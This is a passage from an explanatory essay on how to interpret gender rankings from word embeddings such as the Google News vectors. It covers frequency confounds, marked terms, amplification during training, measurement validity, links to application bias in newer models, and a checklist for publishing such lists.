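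The proof assumes that the inner products are exactly right and that only the vectors' lengths introduce error. Vectors trained on shuffled text, however, seem to contain frequency information that the co-occurrence statistics don't justify. RIPA keeps the original lengths, so it fixes the first problem but not necessarily the second. Neither argument supports treating a small cosine difference as a departure from neutrality when one anchor word is three times as common as the other.

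### Or is there a masculine default?

Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, found the same male lean but drew a different conclusion. They scored the most frequent words in two embeddings trained on web pages, one made with GloVe and one with fastText, a later relative of word2vec. They used the same sixteen anchor words as Valentini and colleagues. The table shows the share of words that lean male.

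| Most frequent words | GloVe | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 77% | 65% |
| 10,000 | 65% | 58% |
| 100,000 | 55% | 57% |

They consider this direct evidence of a "masculine default" in everyday English, meaning that people treat men as the standard case. They also suggest that women's representation has improved, because fastText, trained on text up to 2017, leans less male than GloVe, trained on text up to 2014. But the embeddings also come from different programs, and word frequency affects the two programs differently. Among the 100,000 most frequent words, fastText leans slightly more male than GloVe.

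The GloVe figures are especially hard to interpret, because GloVe showed the strongest frequency distortion in the Wikipedia experiments. Common words would lean male even in an embedding of shuffled text, so the 77% can't establish a masculine default by itself, though it doesn't rule one out. Valentini and colleagues conclude that the dependence on frequency doesn't come from actual properties of the texts, which goes a little too far. Shuffling proves that frequency can produce the lean without meaning, but meaning could still contribute to it in the original text.

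Part of the disagreement is about what "default" means. Men appear in these texts much more often than women, as counts of "he" and "she" confirm, and Valentini and colleagues call that imbalance itself a bias. But the imbalance doesn't imply that a word such as "year" is used differently around men. If a text has three times as many sentences about men as about women, and "year" appears in the same share of each, its PMI score is zero.

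Several tests could separate the two readings:

- **Subtract a shuffled baseline.** Train one embedding on the original text and others on shuffled copies, and subtract each word's shuffled score from its original one. A genuine masculine default should leave a male lean among common words.
- **Balance the anchors.** Remove sentences with "he", or duplicate sentences with "she", until the two words are equally frequent. The lean should mostly disappear if frequency causes it.
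- **Use a pair with the opposite imbalance.** "Girl" is a little more common than "boy" in Wikipedia. If frequency is the cause, common words should lean slightly female with this pair, whereas a masculine default should make them lean male with any sensible pair.

Only the last test can be run with Google's file alone, because the first two also need the news articles. Researchers have treated the order of the words in the file as a frequency ranking. If that is correct, the order shows which word in each pair is more common in the news.

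Common words in Wikipedia show no extra male lean when measured by PMI. This is the closest thing to a completed test, and it favours the frequency explanation, at least for direct co-occurrence. PMI can't detect a male default that works through shared contexts.

### Controlling for frequency in twelve models

In *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, Guilbeault and Desikan (2026) scored about 40,000 words and 63,000 phrases for gender in twelve language models, including the Google News embedding. They compared the scores with people's ratings of how concrete each term is. More abstract terms tend to score as more male in all twelve models when words and phrases are combined, and in eleven of them for single words.

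They checked whether frequency explains their result, but not whether common words lean male. In Google News, the correlation between male lean and concreteness is −0.115 for single words, and it strengthens to a coefficient of −0.158 when they control for frequency. For phrases it weakens from −0.322 to −0.178, so the frequency of the component words accounts for nearly half of it. With all their controls, including length, part of speech and emotional tone, the coefficients are −0.220 for single words and −0.157 for phrases. Removing a straight-line effect of frequency therefore leaves a real pattern of meaning in the gender scores.

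Their figures also allow a rough estimate of how much common words lean male, which the study doesn't report. For standardised measures, the coefficient of concreteness with frequency controlled is

$$\beta=\frac{r_{gc}-r_{gf}\,r_{cf}}{1-r_{cf}^2}$$

where $r_{gc}$ is the correlation of male lean with concreteness, $r_{gf}$ that of male lean with frequency, and $r_{cf}$ that of concreteness with frequency. The study gives $r_{cf}$ as 0.17, so we can solve for $r_{gf}$:

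| Model | Concreteness alone | With frequency controlled | Implied correlation of male lean with frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, Wikipedia and newswire | −0.076 | −0.137 | 0.34 |
| word2vec, Google News | −0.115 | −0.158 | 0.23 |
| fastText | −0.070 | −0.089 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 Embedding | −0.209 | −0.219 | 0.02 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | −0.150 | −0.144 | −0.06 |
| BERT | −0.113 | −0.033 | −0.48 |

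These estimates are approximate because the frequencies come from film and television subtitles and because 0.17 may not be exactly right for the words each model covers.

The link between word frequency and male association is strongest in GloVe, as it was in the Wikipedia experiments, close to zero in the two recent embedding models, and strongly reversed in BERT. If common English words simply had male associations, the models should roughly agree on how male those words are. The models learned from different texts, which could explain some of the disagreement, but it fits an effect of the program better than a fact about English.

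The figure of 0.23 for Google News suggests that the trend extends beyond the top 100 words, but the effect is modest. A word one standard deviation more frequent than another would score about 0.23 standard deviations more male, or about 0.012 using the standard deviation of 0.053 that Zhang and colleagues found for the cosine difference. "Carpenter", "mason" and "mechanic" lie within 0.003 of each other, so frequency could easily change their order. "Nurse" and "carpenter" are 0.386 apart, which no plausible difference in frequency could explain.

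A list maker can check for this problem without the training articles by subtracting from each candidate's gender score the average score of the thousand or so words nearest to it in frequency rank. An occupation that ranks near either end because of its frequency will then move towards the middle. The correction would also remove a real masculine default, if there is one, so it makes sense to publish both versions of the ranking.

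### "Male nurse"

Frequency can also mislead because writers mention gender more often when it is unexpected, which is why "male nurse" is a more common phrase than "female nurse". Linguists call the form with the extra label "marked".

Suppose a newspaper mentions 1,000 nurses, 900 of them women and 100 of them men. If its writers add "female" for 1% of the women and "male" for 20% of the men, "female nurse" will appear 9 times and "male nurse" 20 times, even though 90% of the nurses are women. Pronouns are much less affected, because writers call a nurse "she" or "he" whether or not the gender is surprising.

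"Nurse" is still closer to the female words in Google News, so Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that embeddings can sometimes avoid the problem by learning from wider contexts.

The embedding doesn't avoid this entirely, since the word "male" falls on the female side of the gender direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues mention "male nurse", "male escort" and sentences such as "she was assaulted by the male" as possible reasons. All three put "male" in passages that are otherwise about women or about jobs that people associate with women.

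In the Wikipedia counts, "female" occurs about 8 times for every 100 uses of "she", while "male" occurs about 1.5 times for every 100 uses of "he". Writers evidently label women as female much more readily than men as male. Some of these uses describe animals or plants, so the ratios don't purely measure how people are described, but they are what one would expect if men were the unmarked case.

This makes "female" and "male" a poor anchor pair, even though their definitions are clear. The difference between their vectors partly reflects when writers mention gender. Both words also lean female, but subtracting one vector from the other removes that shared lean. Of the ten pairs Bolukbasi and colleagues compared, this one was the worst at sorting stereotyped words.

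Marking may affect adjectives as well. Caliskan and colleagues found 857 adjectives among the 10,000 most frequent female-leaning words in GloVe and 495 among the 10,000 most frequent male-leaning ones. They think this may be because writers treat women as the exception and describe them more. The difference was much smaller in fastText, at 570 against 524, so the evidence that marking affects adjectives isn't firm. Still, adjective scores as a group may not be centred on zero, which is a reason to compare an adjective's score with those of other adjectives.

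### How training amplifies associations

Even without frequency effects, a gender score wouldn't simply reproduce the association in the text. Ethayarajh and colleagues measured the difference for skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia. For each word, they used co-occurrence counts to calculate the RIPA score that a perfect embedding would give it, then compared that with the actual score. Both scores are averages over ten anchor pairs, and negative scores indicate a female association.

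| Word | In the text | In the vectors |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | −0.190 | −1.047 |
| housekeeper | −0.132 | −0.927 |
| doctor | −0.135 | −0.059 |
| architect | −0.063 | 0.162 |
| queen | −0.365 | −0.826 |
| king | 0.058 | 0.200 |
| ballpark | 0.254 | 0.050 |
| hormonal | −0.326 | −0.551 |

"Nurse" scores more than five times as female in the vectors as in the text. The order of the occupations also changes. In the text, "doctor" and "housekeeper" lean female by almost the same amount, but in the vectors "housekeeper" is one of the most female words in the table and "doctor" is close to neutral. "Architect" is the sixth most male occupation on the Google News list, but it leans slightly female by direct co-occurrence in Wikipedia.

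The change in the average score depends on the kind of word. For 68 words from stereotyped analogies, the average absolute score rose from 0.253 in the text to 0.450 in the vectors. For 164 words that are gendered by definition or otherwise appropriately gendered, it rose from 0.231 to 0.522. For 200 randomly chosen words that the researchers expected to be neutral, it hardly changed, from 0.125 to 0.119. Individual scores in this group still changed a good deal, as those for "ballpark" and "hormonal" did.

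Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the amplification to shared contexts. An embedding has too few dimensions to reproduce every count, so words that occur in similar contexts end up closer together than expected from their direct co-occurrence. "Nurse" can therefore move towards "she" by resembling other words that lean female. Rekabsaz and colleagues found that context words such as "midwife" and "matron" contribute to the score of "nurse", which fits this explanation. "Ballpark" presumably resembles fewer words with the same lean, so the lean it has in the text mostly disappears.

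The researchers' choice of words probably exaggerates the effect. The stereotyped words come from analogies that Bolukbasi and colleagues generated from the Google News embedding, so their vectors were already known to be strongly gendered in one embedding. Such words are likely to score high in another embedding for the same reasons. A fairer sample would start with words that lean strongly in the text, or with a complete list of occupations, and then look at the vectors. The text scores also depend on two constants that the researchers had to estimate. An error in those could change the apparent amplification, but it couldn't explain why "housekeeper" and "doctor" moved so far apart.

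These figures are for skip-gram trained on Wikipedia. The same process probably affects the Google News embedding, because CBOW, the method used to train it, also learns from shared contexts, but measuring the effect would require the articles. If "nurse" were amplified there as much as in Wikipedia, its place at the female end would still reflect a real skew in the text, but the size of its score would be a poor measure of how often journalists wrote "nurse" near "she" rather than "he".

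## What a ranked list can and cannot show about bias

Writers cite ranked lists to support four claims: that news text associates a word such as "nurse" with women, that people hold the stereotype, that the embedding is biased, and that systems built on it do harm. Each claim needs evidence that the list doesn't contain.

| Claim | What it needs besides the list | What exists for Google News |
|---|---|---|
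| News text associates the word with women | Counts from the articles | No counts, because the articles are not public |
| People hold the stereotype | Ratings or experiments with people | Crowd ratings of occupations, but of very few listed adjectives |
| The embedding is biased | A stated standard for an unbiased score, and scores that survive a change of anchor words | Usually an unstated standard of equal closeness, and moderate agreement between anchor pairs |
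| Systems that use it do harm | A real system whose results are worse for one group | Experiments with other embeddings |

### What a score stands for

Social scientists have long measured things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence or social class. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies their methods to computer systems. It distinguishes the construct, which is what one wants to measure, from its operationalisation, which is the quantity one calculates. In a gender ranking, the construct might be a stereotype about nurses, and the operationalisation is a difference between cosines.

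A measure can differ from what it is meant to measure. For example, some American hospitals chose patients for extra care with models that predicted future medical costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But costs also depend on access to care. In one such model, only 18% of the selected patients were Black, and Black and white patients with the same predicted costs differed in health.

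Predicted cost looked like a sensible measure of need. Jacobs and Wallach call this plausibility face validity and compare it to a "sniff test" that a measure has to pass, though passing proves little. Much of the published lists' persuasiveness comes from face validity. "Nurse" looks right at the female end, although "protege" and "aimless" don't at the male end.

Stricter tests check whether a score agrees with other measures of the same construct (convergent validity), avoids tracking something else (discriminant validity) and predicts related outcomes (predictive validity). The occupation scores have fairly good convergent validity, since they correlate with crowd ratings and workforce figures. Their discriminant validity is weaker, because word frequency and sports coverage may also affect them. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (Van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) lists grammatical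 gender as something else a bias score can pick up by accident, and "maestro" may be an example even in English.

They also warn that a score twice as high needn't mean twice as much bias, and that a measure may separate strong bias from extreme bias well but fail to separate moderate bias from none.

### From the vectors to the news and its readers

For "nurse", the claim about news text is probably true, since the word also leans clearly female in the Wikipedia counts. The claim is riskier for "architect", which is on the male list from Google News but leans slightly female in the Wikipedia counts. Van der Wal and colleagues treat bias in the training text and bias in the model as separate constructs because the text influences the model, but other steps can also add bias.

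The best case for embeddings as evidence about a whole culture comes from Garg and colleagues. Researchers can't survey the Americans of 1910, but they can train an embedding on the surviving books from each decade and look for changes. An error that is the same in every decade, such as a badly chosen anchor word, largely cancels out in that comparison. Garg and colleagues also checked their scores against census data and old surveys before interpreting them. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), who are sceptical about other uses of such scores in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, still recommend them for describing human texts.

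This argument gives little support to a single list from Google News, because there is no earlier Google News embedding to compare it with. Van der Wal and colleagues add that a score can validly measure a model's bias without validly measuring society's.

A match between the ranking and census data doesn't show that the ranking measures stereotypes. Van der Wal and colleagues point out that people could still think of a job as male when most of its workers are women, and that a job could be strongly stereotyped even if its workforce is only slightly skewed toward one gender.

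### Biased compared with what?

*Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* defines social bias as the distance between observed associations and a set of reference associations, which the researcher has to choose. The reference could be equal association with women and men, the make-up of the workforce, or the model's training text. A translation program that perfectly reproduces the associations in its training text is unbiased if that text is the reference, but may be badly biased if the reference is equal association.

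For word embeddings, the paper's measure starts with a word's cosine with the female average, $a_f$, and with the male average, $a_m$. It turns them into shares that add up to 1 and compares these with reference shares $r_f$ and $r_m$:

$$\text{bias}=\left|\frac{a_f}{a_f+a_m}-r_f\right|+\left|\frac{a_m}{a_f+a_m}-r_m\right|$$

In Chan's figures, "nurse" has cosines of 0.447 and 0.219, so its shares are 0.67 female and 0.33 male. If the reference is equal association, its bias is 0.34 towards women. If the reference is a workforce that is 90% women, its bias is 0.46 towards men, because its female share is below 0.90.

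That second result is due more to the scale than to nurses. "Carpenter", with shares of 0.38 and 0.62, would likewise seem not male enough. Words for people have sizeable cosines with both sets of anchor words, so shares of 0.9 are rare. Comparing the scores with the workforce only makes sense after fitting them to jobs whose share of women is known, as Garg and colleagues did with their regression.

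Bolukbasi and colleagues' standard is that every word that isn't gendered by definition should be equally close to male and female words. This is a reasonable ideal for an embedding used in a hiring system, but a poor standard for one used to describe newspapers, because an embedding in which "nurse" was exactly neutral would probably describe the articles less accurately.

Zhang and colleagues raise a different problem that no choice of reference solves. A score might reflect stereotypes in the text, an artifact of how the program builds the vectors, or noise, and they argue that researchers often assume it reflects stereotypes without showing that it does. Their best evidence is that many occupations switch between leaning male and leaning female when the anchor words change. This casts doubt on weak leans but not on the lean of "nurse". They say they aren't arguing that embeddings are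 free of bias.

Researchers can measure bias without agreeing on one definition of it, but each study has to say which definition it uses. Van der Wal and colleagues compare bias to intelligence, which psychologists study productively without a consensus definition.

### Do the scores predict unfair behaviour?

Bolukbasi and colleagues make the best case that the associations are dangerous. In their search-engine example, even a slight gender association could rank John's page above Mary's. Many programs used the same public vectors, so one flaw could spread widely. They add that a flattering association can also do harm if a word like "attractive" displaces one like "professional". These harms were plausible in 2016, but they didn't test for them in a working system.

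Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues ran such a test. They trained embeddings with word2vec and fastText, altered them to weaken or strengthen their gender associations, and built working systems on each version. Some systems detected hateful tweets, and others did coreference resolution, which means working out whom a pronoun refers to. For example, in "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients," the test replaces "he" with "she" and checks whether the system gets worse at linking the pronoun to the physician.

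"Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias" compares embeddings' scores on the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) with unfair behaviour in hundreds of English and Spanish systems. It uses WEAT's standard lists of words about careers, maths, science, family and the arts. The paper reports no correlation that held in all conditions. The clearest was a moderate one for coreference with word2vec. For hate speech detection in English, the direction of one correlation depended on whether the training text or the finished vectors had been altered. The paper advises developers to test applications directly.

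Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the two sides of this comparison measured different things, since the WEAT lists covered subjects such as maths and art while the coreference test covered jobs. They therefore took stereotypically male and female occupations from the coreference test and used "he", "him", "she" and "her" as anchor words. The resulting score is very close to a gender ranking because it compares the average gender scores of two groups of jobs. The table shows this score's rank correlation with unfair behaviour across word2vec embeddings with different amounts of bias.

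| Task | Words matched to the task | Standard WEAT lists |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, without grammatical clues | 0.83 | 0.06 to 0.10 |
| Coreference, with grammatical clues | 0.91 | −0.14 to −0.09 |
| Hate speech against men and women | 0.21 | −0.12 to −0.08 |

This is the strongest evidence that gender scores for occupations can matter in an application. The contrast between the columns slightly overstates the case, though, because Katô and Miyao changed two things at once. In the first column's embeddings, they had also strengthened or weakened the associations of the task's own words. In the second column's, they had altered words about careers, maths, science and the arts, so the job words may have moved much less.

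The correlations also compare whole embeddings with one another. They suggest that a system will behave more stereotypically if its embedding separates male and female jobs more, but not that it will treat "nurse" worse than "librarian" because "nurse" ranks higher. A low WEAT score does not prove that a system is fair, since a gap of about 0.1 in F1 (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) remained at a score of zero.

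For hate speech, even the matched words predicted little. Katô and Miyao suggest this is because a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hateful. The vectors of single words are likely to be less informative about tasks that depend more on whole sentences.

An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) compared individual occupations in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*. They built a gender direction inside four language models from the ten standard anchor pairs, leaving out Mary and John. They inserted 470 first names into the same 270 biographies for each of 28 occupations and asked the models to name the person's job. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, recognised dietitians more often when they had female names and pastors more often when they had male names.

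For each occupation, they also checked whether names further towards the female end of the gender direction raised the probability that the model gave it. Across the 28 occupations, this internal measure had a rank correlation with the actual bias of 0.61 in Llama and 0.76 in Mistral-7B. But it missed the bias for "nurse" and "journalist" and falsely indicated bias for "physician" and "accountant". The measure also uses the probabilities that the model assigns to each job, not just the vectors, so a list based on vectors alone would probably do worse.

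A strong association in a model can also have little effect on its decisions. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) asked eight recent language models to guess the social status of people with various Chilean surnames. Seven gave upper-class surnames clearly higher status than common ones. The largest gap was 62 percentage points, in Gemini 3.6 Flash. The models then judged applicants for jobs, fellowships, university places and legal aid whose files were identical apart from the name. In five models, the difference in judgments between upper-class and common surnames was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation.

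Across the eight models, the correlation between the strength of the association and the difference in treatment was only 0.20. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, so a strong link remains possible. There was also very little unequal treatment to predict. The direct comparison within each model is better evidence, and it showed large associations alongside tiny differences in decisions. The files contained relevant qualifications, and names might matter more when a model has less information.

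Other recent results on the link between a model's underlying bias and its behaviour are mixed. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes a weak link in some studies of fine-tuned models and a stronger one in some studies of prompting and summarisation. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) used the same measure for both and found that underlying bias can carry over into behaviour. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* found that GPT-2's internal vectors were more biased than its training text, but its generated text was not.

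Testing the application is often easier. *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages* (2025) searched a collection of job titles for "abogado" and "abogada", the masculine and feminine Spanish words for "lawyer", and got different rankings of matching jobs. When the collection contained only masculine titles, searches using the masculine form gave better results in 19 of 20 combinations of model and language. Some of that advantage must come from matching word endings, but a woman who types "abogada" still gets worse results.

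### The same test in newer models

*Bias in Text Embedding Models* (Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) ran an occupation test on nine models that can turn whole passages into vectors. The scores compare an occupation's similarity to "woman" and "man", and to "girl" and "boy". The paper lists 58 occupations, including 23 of the 24 words from the famous Google News list, so the study comes close to a replication. The table shows eight of the nine models.

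| Model | Most female | Most male |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 | nurse, nanny, housekeeper | captain, maestro, mechanic |
| Amazon Titan | secretary, hairdresser, nurse | maestro, manager, captain |
| Cohere | homemaker, nurse, housekeeper | captain, manager, skipper |
| OpenAI ada-002 | homemaker, socialite, nurse | manager |
| Voyage | socialite, secretary, nanny | mechanic, chief, skipper |
| BAAI | sheriff, hairdresser, nurse, cleaner | boss, CEO, manager |
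| BERT-large | broadcaster, interior designer, bookkeeper | protege, mechanic, tailor |
| Llama-2-70b | guidance counselor, construction worker, supervisor | none |

The first five rows look much like Google News. "Nurse", "homemaker", "captain" and "maestro" seem to lean the same way in many models, so their places on the original list weren't peculiar to one embedding. The last three rows are less similar. For example, "broadcaster" is at the male end in Google News but is among the most female words in BERT-large.

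Some of this probably reflects the models more than gender. The BAAI model has "zh", the code for Chinese, in its name, but the occupations were in English. BERT was trained to predict missing words and Llama-2 to continue a text, and neither kind of training is meant to make the cosine between two short inputs meaningful.

Llama-2 puts every occupation on the female side, and BERT-large puts most of them on the male side. If "woman" is closer than "man" to text in general, every word will lean female, so these results don't show that one model favours women and the other men. Subtracting the average score of all the occupations would remove that shift, but "construction worker" would still be one of the most female jobs in Llama-2.

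Rakivnenko and colleagues also conclude from the sizes of the scores that some models are more biased than others. The top score in Amazon's model is about 0.15, for "secretary", and the top score in AI21's is about 0.035, for "nurse". But cosines may vary much more in one model than in another, so a fair comparison would first divide each score by the model's standard deviation. The scores also depend on the anchor words. In Cohere's model, "lawyer", "accountant" and "cleaner" lean female with "girl" and "boy" but male with "woman" and "man".

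BERT and later language models give a word a different vector in each sentence, so a list made from newspaper sentences could differ from one made from a misogynistic forum. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* therefore argues that it is a mistake to report a single bias value for such a model.

Context doesn't always change a word's measured gender, though. *Is She Even Relevant?* trained a Dutch BERT model and measured the gender of occupation words in short sentences such as "Zij is een loodgieter" ("She is a plumber"). The vectors often didn't reflect the pronoun when it went against the stereotype, and job titles that Dutch uses for both genders tended to stay on the male side even after "she".

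Specialised training doesn't necessarily reduce gender bias either. *Unified Work Embeddings* (2025) presents a model for matching jobs with skills. The model linked gender with occupation about as strongly as the general model it was built from on one test, and more strongly on another.

### What to publish beside a list

Van der Wal and colleagues offer a long set of questions for designers of bias measures and encourage candour about the answers, even if the answer is that a choice seemed unimportant and the researcher took the easier option. For a gender ranking, most of the work takes an afternoon:

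1. Write down the claim before computing anything, including what an unbiased score would be.
2. Publish the whole candidate list, with its source, the rule for leaving words out and the exact spelling of each entry.
3. Name the embedding file, the anchor words and the formula, and say whether the vectors have length 1. Score the anchor words too, which will expose a misprint or swapped labels.
4. Give the score of every candidate, not just the top twelve, along with the average and standard deviation.
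5. Add an interval for each score and each rank by resampling the anchor pairs, and repeat the ranking in a second embedding.
6. Show each word's frequency rank, and its score after subtracting the average for equally common words.
7. Score the same candidates with random pairs of words, to show how extreme a list can get by chance.
8. Compare the scores with outside data that fit the claim: article counts for a claim about text, ratings for one about stereotypes, and a system's actual output for one about harm.
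9. Say what the list should not be used for.

Readers can judge a published list by checking which of these steps are missing. The lists by Bolukbasi and colleagues and by Garg and colleagues agree well with outside data on occupations, but neither includes intervals or a frequency check.

The wording of the conclusion matters as much as the calculation. Take the sentence "The news calls women hysterical." It says that journalists apply the word to women, which a vector can't show. An article in which a woman calls a comedian hysterical would also bring the word closer to "she". To support the sentence, someone would have to read a sample of articles and count how often "hysterical" describes a woman or a man, relative to how often the articles describe each at all. The evidence that exists supports something narrower:

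Garg and colleagues ranked personality adjectives in the Google News embedding by how much closer they were to female words than to male words, and "hysterical" came fourth. The news articles used to train the embedding are not public, so it is unclear how much of this ranking comes from descriptions of women and how much from other uses of the word, such as to mean "very funny".
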